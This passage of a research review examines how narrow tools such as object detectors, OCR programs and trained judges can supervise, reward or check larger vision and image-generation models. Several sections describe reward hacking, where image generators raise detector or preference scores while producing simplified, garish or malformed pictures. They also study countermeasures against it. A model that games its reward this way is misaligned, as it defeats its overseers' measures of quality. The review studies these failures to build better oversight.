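|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 67.0% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 84% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 30.6% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 64.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 90% |
| Quick drawings | 46.7% | 45.6% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 39% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 85.3% | – |
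| Sketches | 52.3% | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 82% |

PGR is meaningless for photographs because the teacher was within 0.3 points of the ceiling. With the simplest method, CLIP ended up below its teacher on five of the six kinds of picture. A stronger student therefore doesn't automatically surpass a weak teacher, and the training method matters a great deal.

The teacher's accuracy mattered little. On clip art, Li and colleagues tried five teachers with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the students that learned prototypes from them all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. Most of the students' accuracy must have come from what they already knew. Results on quick drawings from an online game support this explanation. CLIP is poor at recognizing these drawings without help, and the student gained little from its teacher there.

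### Why known classes are an easy case

In all of these vision experiments, each picture has one right answer from a fixed list, and the teacher has learned from correct examples of every class. A narrow tool that supervises a general model has neither advantage. It can label only the claims it covers, so it might teach a captioning model to count cups without giving any signal about whether a person is a farmer. The classification experiments don't measure whether better answers about objects carry over to other claims.

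A detector's errors are also more likely to be systematic outside its training domain. In one published example, Grounding DINO repeatedly labels baseball caps as helmets. A student model might avoid learning this error if it already distinguishes caps from helmets well, but the repeated wrong labels would push it toward the mistake.

Burns and colleagues give two other reasons their tests may be too easy. Their students had seen human-level work during pretraining, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the models already had. A future model's knowledge might go beyond anything people wrote down. Future models may also represent human behavior so well that imitating the supervisor is easier than answering correctly. A vision model that has learned how detectors behave could similarly predict what Grounding DINO would report instead of what the picture shows.

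When a student model surpasses its teacher, comparing their outputs can't confirm it, because the student is marked wrong wherever it avoids one of the teacher's errors. The developer still needs human labels or another tool to find out whether the student is right when the two disagree.

### A detector's score as the reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model answers to imitate. In a common version, GRPO, a generator makes several pictures for each prompt and a reward program scores them. Training makes a picture more likely if its reward $R_i$ is above the group's average:

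$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes a picture more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Reward hacking occurs when the generator raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with Grounding DINO as the reward. In separate runs, the reward was HPS (a predictor of which pictures people prefer), a fine-tuned general model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, or HPS and Grounding DINO combined. The researchers tracked eight automatic measures over about 3,000 training steps.

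When Grounding DINO was the reward, its score rose steadily, but predicted human preference and automatic scores for beauty and image quality fell. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects at the center. Objects are easier to detect in such pictures, and the reward does not depend on whether their surroundings are convincing. When HPS was the reward, colors became garish and objects less accurate, and several measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

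All four rewards led to malformed pictures, including warped tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether the rewards penalized such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which both pictures came from the same prompt but only one was malformed. Grounding DINO scored the well-formed picture higher in 46 pairs, the malformed one higher in 13, and both the same in 143.

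These ties explain much of the failure. When the detector scored two pictures differently, it gave the well-formed one the higher score 78% of the time. But when a well-formed and a malformed picture get the same reward, training makes both more or less likely by the same amount, so the generator doesn't learn to avoid the malformed one. The detector may have been correct in many of these pairs, since a racket with a bent frame is still recognizably a racket, but the developers also needed to know whether the object was well formed. A more accurate detector might not help, because it could recognize malformed objects more reliably.

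The fine-tuned general model did about as poorly as Grounding DINO. It gave both pictures the same score on 149 pairs and scored the malformed picture higher on 14.

### Whether the pictures got worse

The evidence against the detector reward is less clear outside the eight tracked measures. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge pictures from a separate test, and its scores are converted to a 100-point scale in the table. The overall score is weighted 70% for whether the picture shows what the prompt calls for, 20% for realism and 10% for beauty. Janus-Pro has versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers added the artifact reward used in the last two rows.

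| Reward | 1B, realism | 1B, overall | 7B, realism | 7B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 35.5 | 27.8 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 41.0 | 32.9 | 51.7 | 46.9 |
| HPS | 45.2 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 45.1 |
| Grounding DINO and HPS | 48.1 | 37.9 | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| Grounding DINO and artifact reward | 55.5 | 38.2 | 63.0 | 49.4 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.1 | 64.7 | 52.3 |

Training on the detector's score improved the smaller generator's realism and overall score, even though the automatic quality scores had fallen during training. The larger generator's realism fell, and its overall score barely changed. A detector may therefore help a generator that often leaves out objects but do little for one that usually includes them. Two generators aren't enough to establish this, and the scores came from a general model rather than people.

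Combining Grounding DINO with HPS produced better results than either alone at both sizes. The two rewards have different weaknesses, so a picture that scores too high on one may score lower on the other. The combination still produced oversaturated and malformed pictures because neither reward reliably penalized malformed objects.

The researchers therefore added a reward for that specific problem. ArtifactReward asks a general vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

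$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers used about 200 labeled pictures to improve the question's wording automatically. This reward scored the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the malformed one higher in 39, with two ties. Adding this reward to Grounding DINO raised the larger generator's realism score from 51.7 to 63.0 and its overall score from 46.9 to 49.4.

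The extra reward is useful, but it comes from a general model, so a developer who relies on it is no longer supervising with narrow tools alone. The reward also orders about one pair in five wrongly, so a model trained for longer could presumably learn to exploit those errors too.

### Rewarding tool checks only after a correct answer

Rewards that include tools can produce real improvements when something outside the tools limits their influence. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mark the objects it mentions with points as it reasons about a picture. Their verifier, Argos, locates each object with an open-vocabulary detector and a segmentation model. A point counts as correct if it falls within the object's mask. A larger general model also scores whether the reasoning fits the answer.

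Argos first compares the final answer with a reference answer, however. With the weights used in the experiments, the reward for a question about a still picture is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 + G + 0.1\,Q}{2.1} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

where $G$ is the share of points that fall on the right object and $Q$ is the reasoning score. Suppose a model answers correctly, places three of four points correctly and gets 0.8 for its reasoning. Its reward is 0.87. If all four points miss, the reward is 0.51, which is still more than any wrong answer can earn. A detector error can change the ranking of right answers, but it can't make a wrong answer beat a right one.

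The trained model did better than the original on all eight main benchmarks for spatial reasoning, hallucination and planning. On HallusionBench, a hallucination test, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 49.7%. But training began with imitating carefully selected reasoning, so these gains don't show how much the tools added.

A smaller experiment started with a reward based only on correct answers and added the other parts one at a time. Adding the detector and segmentation score raised results on four benchmarks, lowered them on three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Adding the reasoning score raised the average by another 0.8 points.

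The tools had a clearer effect on the points. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model's points rapidly became less accurate during training, and its answers to unfamiliar questions got worse. With Argos, the model kept pointing at relevant objects, which lets a person see what evidence it is using. A model could still earn a high $G$ by marking one obvious object and leaving out the harder ones.

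The design needs reference answers, which exist for a training set of questions but not for a new caption that nobody has checked. If the model answers questions better than the people who supply the references, the first step will start giving zero to correct answers.

### Reference pictures and limits on drift

An image prompt has no single correct answer, so in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reference pictures instead. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 to draw readable text, with an OCR program as the reward. Text accuracy, which the reward measured, rose from 58% to 91%, but people rated the pictures lower than the original model's for beauty and quality.

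The researchers then rewarded each picture for its OCR score and for its similarity to a reference picture:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity}$$

Text accuracy was again 91%, and people found the new pictures more beautiful than those from training on OCR alone in 85.3% of comparisons. The second reward reduced the side effect, but beauty was still slightly worse than with the original model.

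The references came from Qwen-Image, a better generator than Stable Diffusion 3. This makes the experiment a poor model of overseeing a frontier system, because a developer with the best generator can't get references from a better one. Photographs could be realistic references, but there may be none that match an unusual prompt.

Adding a second reward doesn't always produce a good balance. When the researchers combined OCR with PickScore, another predictor of human preference, the OCR reward apparently dominated. Text accuracy reached 91%, but the PickScore result was 21.60, slightly below the original model's 21.70.

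Another common safeguard is to penalize the generator for moving away from its starting point during training. Researchers measure the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original and trained generators, then subtract a multiple of it from the reward. In Mao and colleagues' test, the penalty reduced text accuracy from 91% to 80%, and the pictures still looked worse than with the reference method. The penalty measures only how much the model has changed, not whether the changes are harmful, so a strong penalty blocks useful learning along with hacking. A weak one may only delay the hacking.

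### Updating the judge during training

A fixed reward lets the generator keep exploiting the same weakness, so Mao and colleagues also updated the reward model, PickScore, as the generator changed. When PickScore's average score for generated pictures exceeded its average for the reference pictures, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained part of PickScore to rate the references higher. They then trained the generator against the updated PickScore.

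PickScore was almost the same after training with a fixed judge (22.82) as with an updated one (22.78), but people preferred the images from the model trained with the updated judge in 70.0% of image-quality comparisons. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed this difference.

The researchers didn't update the OCR program in this way because it follows a fixed rule. For a more flexible reward, they added a small trainable classifier to DINOv2, a general image encoder unrelated to Grounding DINO despite the name. They trained the classifier to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones and used its output as the reward. Text accuracy rose from 59% to 69%, a much smaller gain than with OCR as the reward, but the pictures improved. People found them more beautiful than the original model's in 72.4% of comparisons, and the GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

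*No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2026) uses feedback from general models to update a narrow tool. Its system, VALOR, answers spatial questions using a language model that writes short programs, which call Grounding DINO, a depth estimator and a VQA model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores whether each program follows a sensible plan. VALOR trains the program writer on those scores, without using correct answers. On 100 outputs, Gemini's judgments matched human labels 87% of the time, compared with 15% and 7% for two smaller open models.

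To improve Grounding DINO, the researchers lowered its cut-off so that it would propose too many boxes. A general vision model removed implausible boxes, checked the rest up close and discarded duplicates. The researchers then fine-tuned the detector on the remaining 30,826 boxes. In a manual check of 100 samples, correct boxes made up 75% of the correct, wrong and missed boxes combined.

In this experiment, improving the detector's perception helped more than improving the reasoning about its output. Replacing the original detector with the new one, with the programs unchanged, raised accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by 4.4 points on average. On a counting test, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.9%. Training the program writer alone had added 1.5 points on average and slightly lowered both counting scores.

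This is a practical way to keep an aging detector useful, but as with Grounding PI, the detector may become more accurate while sharing more errors with the general model. If the general model that filters the boxes also mistakes caps for helmets, the detector can keep making that mistake after training. Human labels on a sample of the new boxes would show whether the detector had learned such errors from them.

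## Selection experiments: choosing among answers when only parts can be checked

A training reward has to score a complete output, but often no tool can judge a complete answer. If a model describes a scan as a chest X-ray with fluid around the left lung, a program may be able to confirm that the scan is a chest X-ray but not that there is fluid. A partial check can still help when the model produces several different answers, because it may support one and contradict another.

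Developers already sample many answers to a question and keep the most common one. Checking single claims is worthwhile only if it works better than this majority vote. It also can't produce a correct answer when every sampled answer is wrong.

### How Best-of-Evidence chooses its checks

Zhang and colleagues' Best-of-Evidence method starts with a fixed pool of answers from one model. It gives each answer a starting score based on how common it is, so the most common answer leads at first. It then splits the answers into claims, merges claims that mean the same thing, and records in a table whether each answer asserts each claim (+1), denies it (−1) or leaves it open (0).

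Each check uses part of a limited budget. For every check that fits in the remaining budget, the program estimates how much it would raise the best score on average and divides that by the amount of budget it would use. It runs the check with the highest result, then updates every answer that asserts or denies the checked claim. It repeats this until the budget runs out or no remaining check seems worthwhile.

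How much a result changes the scores depends on how well that kind of check separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$\kappa = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{right} \mid \text{supported}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{contradicted})\big]$$

$$\text{logit}(\text{new score}) = \text{logit}(\text{old score}) \pm \text{logit}(\kappa), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$, the check changes nothing. Below 0.5, the update reverses direction, because answers the check supports are wrong more often than those it contradicts.

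Suppose a model has given three answers about the café counter. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Starting score | "There are three cups" | "The kettle is red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three cups and a red kettle | 0.45 | +1 | +1 |
| B: four cups and a red kettle | 0.35 | −1 | +1 |
| C: some cups and a red kettle | 0.20 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose both checks have $\kappa = 0.7$. If a detector finds four cups, A's score falls to 0.26 and B's rises to 0.56, so B scores highest. If it finds three, A's score rises to 0.66 and B's falls to 0.19. C's stays at 0.20 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the best score averages 0.61 after the check, a gain of 0.16.

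Checking the kettle's color can't change the choice, because all three answers include the claim that it is red. Their scores rise or fall together, and A's stays the highest. An exact Bayesian calculation would give this check a value of zero, but the practical formula may not. If color checks come out positive 90% of the time, the average best score afterwards is 0.62, so the formula gives the check a gain of 0.17. The program can therefore use part of its budget to check claims that all the answers share.

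### Two theoretical results

The first result limits how much any set of checks can help. Let $F$ be what the selector knows before paying for a check, $T$ the results it buys, and $U$ the quality of each answer, from 0 to 1. The information that the checks add is $I(U; T \mid F)$, and $\Lambda_C$ is the most that any strategy with budget $C$ can obtain. If the selector keeps $m$ answers, their total expected quality rises by at most

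$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\frac{m}{2}\,\Lambda_C}$$

with information measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The proof assumes that the total quality of any $m$ answers, given $F$, doesn't spread more widely around its expected value than independent answers would allow. For a single answer this always holds, because quality lies between 0 and 1. For several it can fail, since answers from one model may tend to be right or wrong together.

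The bound is loose. A check that settles one evenly balanced yes-no question carries 0.69 nats of information, which allows a gain of up to 59 percentage points. To rule out a gain above one point, the checks would have to add less than 0.0002 nats. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate $\Lambda_C$ in their experiments, so the bound doesn't predict their results. It does explain why an accurate check can be useless, since a check adds no information if the selector could already infer its result from the answers.

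The second result is about the number of checks. Take $M$ yes-no claims and a pool with one answer for every combination of them, so $K = 2^M$. Exactly one answer is right, and each is equally likely to be it. Checking the claims one by one identifies the right answer after

$$\log_2 K \text{ checks}$$

because each result halves the pool. Testing whole answers usually eliminates only one at a time, and success with probability $1-\varepsilon$ takes at least

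$$\lceil (1-\varepsilon)K \rceil - 1 \text{ checks.}$$

With 64 answers, that means six checks of claims or 60 checks of whole answers for a success rate above 95%.

The comparison assumes that checks never err and that the claims determine which answer is right. Real pools of answers contain many near-duplicates, and the deciding claim may be one that no tool can test. With 16 answers and four independent checks that are each right 80% of the time, all four results are right only 41% of the time.

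### Four medical tests

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on four sets of questions about medical images. The general model Qwen3-VL-30B generated 16 answers to each question. The checks covered claims such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. A check against a fixed vocabulary or the image's metadata used 1 unit of the budget, using a general model to assess one claim used 4, and using it to assess a whole answer used 8. The main budget was 16 units.

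| Test | Questions | Right answer somewhere in the pool | Majority vote | Best-of-Evidence | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 38 | 32 |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 61.5% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 208 | 165 |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 65.1% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 240 | 182 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 64.7% | 33.4% | 33.8% | 20 | 12 |

A perfect selector would have gained between 19 and 32 points over the vote. Best-of-Evidence gained 0.3 to 0.6 points, or 1% to 2% of that. On VQA-Med and MedXpertQA-MM, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

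Choosing the checks carefully didn't clearly help either. Best-of-Evidence reliably beat random checks of claims only on VQA-Med, by 1.1 points, and random checking did worse there than the plain vote. The comparison was also uneven, since only Best-of-Evidence could request verdicts on whole answers. Without that option, its lead over random checks on MedXpertQA-MM shrank to three questions out of 2,000. On the same test, the gain over the plain vote fluctuated as the budget rose from 1 to 16 units.

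The values of $\kappa$ explain much of this. When the general model judged single claims from the whole image, $\kappa$ was between 0.502 and 0.539. At the upper end, supported answers were right only about eight points more often than contradicted ones. Verdicts on whole answers did better, at 0.608 to 0.715, but the method is meant for cases where no dependable verdict on the whole answer is available. The verdicts on single claims may well have been accurate despite the low $\kappa$. A wrong diagnosis usually comes with the right type of scan and the right organ, so confirming those is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

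Some of the vocabulary checks did worse than chance on PathVQA, with $\kappa$ as low as 0.275. The program can make such a check useful by reversing its results, but only because the researchers estimated $\kappa$ from the correct answers to the same questions. A hospital using the method would need a separate labeled set, and its gains might be even smaller.

The verdicts in these tests came from Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model with roughly eight times as many parameters as the one that wrote the answers, so the tests also don't show a weak judge checking a strong model. Segmentation only prepared the image regions for Qwen3-VL-235B to look at, and a model of the same size graded the final answers in three of the four tests. A narrower tool probably wouldn't have done better with the same claims, though one that could test the finding itself might.

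A fixed scoring rule chooses the final answer, and the method logs every check's source, result and cost, along with the answers it affected. A person can use the log to see which result changed the winning answer, but still has to look at the image to tell whether that result was right. For many of these claims, that person would have to be a doctor.

### Choosing an answer or working it out again

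When a second model picks the right answer from a pool, it may have judged the answers well, or it may have solved the question itself and looked for the match. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures the difference for questions about long videos. A judge first answers without seeing the pool and then chooses from it. The selection increment is

$$\text{accuracy when choosing} - \text{accuracy when answering alone}$$

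On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions that require reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each question. The majority vote was right on 58.9% of the questions, and at least one of the eight answers was right on 78.8%.

| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing from the pool | Compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | 51.8% | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | −1.6 |
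| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +3.1 |

The weakest judge gains the most from the pool, 19.3 points, but still produces a worse result than a vote, so its gain alone overstates how well it selects. On another test, EgoSchema, it tended to pick options near the top of the list regardless of what the video showed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was right more often than the vote when it chose among the pooled answers, even though it was right less often when it answered the questions itself. A judge less accurate than the system it oversees can therefore still improve the result, as a slightly worse counter did in GroundCount. But the evidence is thin, because judges sometimes named an answer that wasn't in the pool. Without credit for those answers, the margin on this test was no longer statistically secure.

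On TempCompass, a set of questions about changes over time, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points when it chose among the pool's answers. It scored about a point higher answering alone, so a developer might as well have asked it directly. None of these judges was a narrow tool. A detector usually can't answer such questions alone, so anything it adds would have to come from choosing among answers.

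Choosing among boxes separates the two roles more cleanly. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, had Grounding DINO propose 300 boxes per picture and trained small programs to pick the one that matched a phrase. Accuracy is then a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{right box proposed}) \times P(\text{right box chosen} \mid \text{proposed})$$

On three standard sets of phrases, the detector proposed the right box for at least 99.8% of them, so nearly every error came from choosing the wrong box. The selectors did best when given a summary that a general model had computed from both the phrase and the picture. With a summary of the phrase alone, accuracy on one of the sets dropped by 15 to 18 points, so the choice depended heavily on the general model's use of the picture.

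The trained selectors also generalized poorly. With enough training data, the best one matched the general model's own boxes on one standard set. On pictures of mostly unfamiliar categories, every selector fell to between 19% and 28%, even though the detector had proposed a correct box for most of the objects. The general model stayed at about 80% on those pictures.

### Calling tools where models disagree

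*DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to find the disputed claims, which Best-of-Evidence has to estimate. Three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answer a question and give their reasons. A language model then lists the points on which they differ and chooses tools to settle them. For example, if one model mentions a cat and another a dog, the language model sends both words to Grounding DINO. Unlike ToolGate, which is trained to predict from a run's text whether a tool call will correct the answer, DART needs no training to decide whether to call a tool.

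The same language model then records whether each answer agrees with each tool's output, and the average becomes that answer's agreement score. The three models receive the tool outputs and scores and answer again. Ovis2, one of the three, then picks the best answer.

| Version of DART | Accuracy on A-OKVQA |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 68.9% |
| Without agreement scores | 67.8% |
| Without the tools that run on a general model | 66.7% |
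| One general model in place of all tools | 66.0% |
| Without any tool output | 65.7% |
| Without the specialized tools | 65.6% |

A-OKVQA tests everyday knowledge about photographs. The same three models scored 65.5% on it when they debated without tools and a judge chose the answer. The specialized tools, which find objects, read text and determine positions, account for about three points. Removing Grounding DINO alone lowered the score by 2.4 points, while removing a second detector, YOLOv11, did not lower it. On two other tests, DART beat debate with a judge by 2.4 points (MMMU) and 1.2 points (NaturalBench).

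The general models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, so Grounding DINO probably detected some objects that they missed. With current frontier models the benefit could be smaller or negative, because the models are prompted to treat tool outputs as facts unless they notice something truly wrong. The prompt for choosing tools describes the OCR program as able to read all text correctly and the detector as able to find any object present, although Grounding DINO misses almost half of the objects in LVIS.

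The agreement score was also a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right. An answer can agree with several tools on minor points and still be wrong on the main one. The score's average calibration error was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the models' own stated confidence.

Like any check that relies on disagreement, DART misses mistakes that all its models share. When Sivakumaran and colleagues used three copies of one model, average disagreements per question fell from 1.32 to 0.49, and accuracy fell to 65.3%.

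In DART, general models make the decisions in both the debate and the final choice of answer. The record is still fairly easy for a person to follow, because it contains the original answers, the point in dispute, the reason for calling each tool and the result. A reader can check a single sentence, such as "there is a cat", against the picture.

### A judge that gathers its own evidence

DART supplies tool outputs to a judge, whereas the judge in ARM-Thinker chooses its own tool calls. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare answers using tools that enlarge part of an image, fetch pages from a long document, or test a text against formal rules. In one case, two answers give different zip codes for the office that receives a complaint form. The untrained model finds 89104 in the document and accepts it. ARM-Thinker searches for the address and retrieves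 five pages, one of which lists the address for complaints as Carson City, 89706.

The tools in *ARM-Thinker* (2026) return very different kinds of output. According to the supplement, the 19 text tools run checks such as counting words or looking for forbidden phrases, and return "True" or "False". Each result is a verdict on a narrow claim, and anyone can repeat the check. The zoom tool returns only an enlarged crop and the document tools return only images of pages, so the judge has to interpret them with its own image encoder. The judge always makes the final decision and can disregard any tool's result.

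The researchers built a test of 1,499 judgments, on which the judge's accuracy rose from 46.1% to 64.6%. Most of the gain came from training. The trained judge scored 59.2% with its tools switched off, so the tools added 5.4 points. Giving the tools to the untrained model lowered its accuracy slightly, to 44.3%, and on a separate test of small visual details its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.3%.

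Results also differed by task. The trained judge scored 73.8% at checking whether a text followed instructions, where the tools give verdicts, and 67.6% on fine visual details. On long documents it scored 52.4%, while GPT-4o scored 58.7%. The judge had to decide whether one answer was right or which of two was better, so guessing would score about 50%. The zip code case is therefore not typical. Finding the right page does not guarantee a correct answer, and the same is true in web search. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, found that an earlier search agent answered wrongly in over 28% of the cases where it had retrieved the evidence it needed.

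A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the answers about images and documents that ARM-Thinker judges, but it wrote the false ones on request, each with a planted mistake. ARM-Thinker therefore may not show that a weak judge can check a strong writer, since mistakes that a strong model makes while trying to be right could be harder to find.

A person can check many of ARM-Thinker's verdicts quickly because the record includes the page or part of the image that the judge looked at. The record doesn't show that the judge relied on that evidence. ARM-Thinker's training, like MEDVISTAGYM's, gave a bonus for a right answer even if the tools had made no difference to it.

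### A box as the reason for a rejection

In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether an image satisfies a prompt. If the model rejects an image, it must draw a box around the error. The training reward for the box is its overlap with a box that marks the known error, so a simple formula can grade the model's reason for rejecting the image.

The alternative was to have the judge explain the error in words and have a language model compare the explanation with a correct one. On ViVerBench, a test of yes-no judgments about images, accuracy was practically the same with boxes (67.1%) as with explanations (67.0%), although the researchers conclude that boxes beat text. The original model scored 65.4%. Grading a box takes 0.02 milliseconds, compared with 20 for an explanation, and doesn't require a second model that the judge could learn to fool during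 training.

At first, the judge was rewarded for its box only if its yes-no verdict was also right, so if it often got the verdict wrong, it seldom learned anything about location. Training the two skills on separate copies of the examples raised accuracy to 68.0%. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 56.5% on counting but fell from 42.0% to 38.0% on mazes.

These verdicts don't use a narrow tool. The overlap formula needs a known error, so it works only in training, and on a new image only a person or another program can check the box. A person can see within a second whether a boxed teapot has an error, such as a second spout, or is a false alarm. An object missing from the picture is harder to mark. The judge also draws no box when it accepts an image, so a reviewer looking for errors it missed has to search the whole picture.
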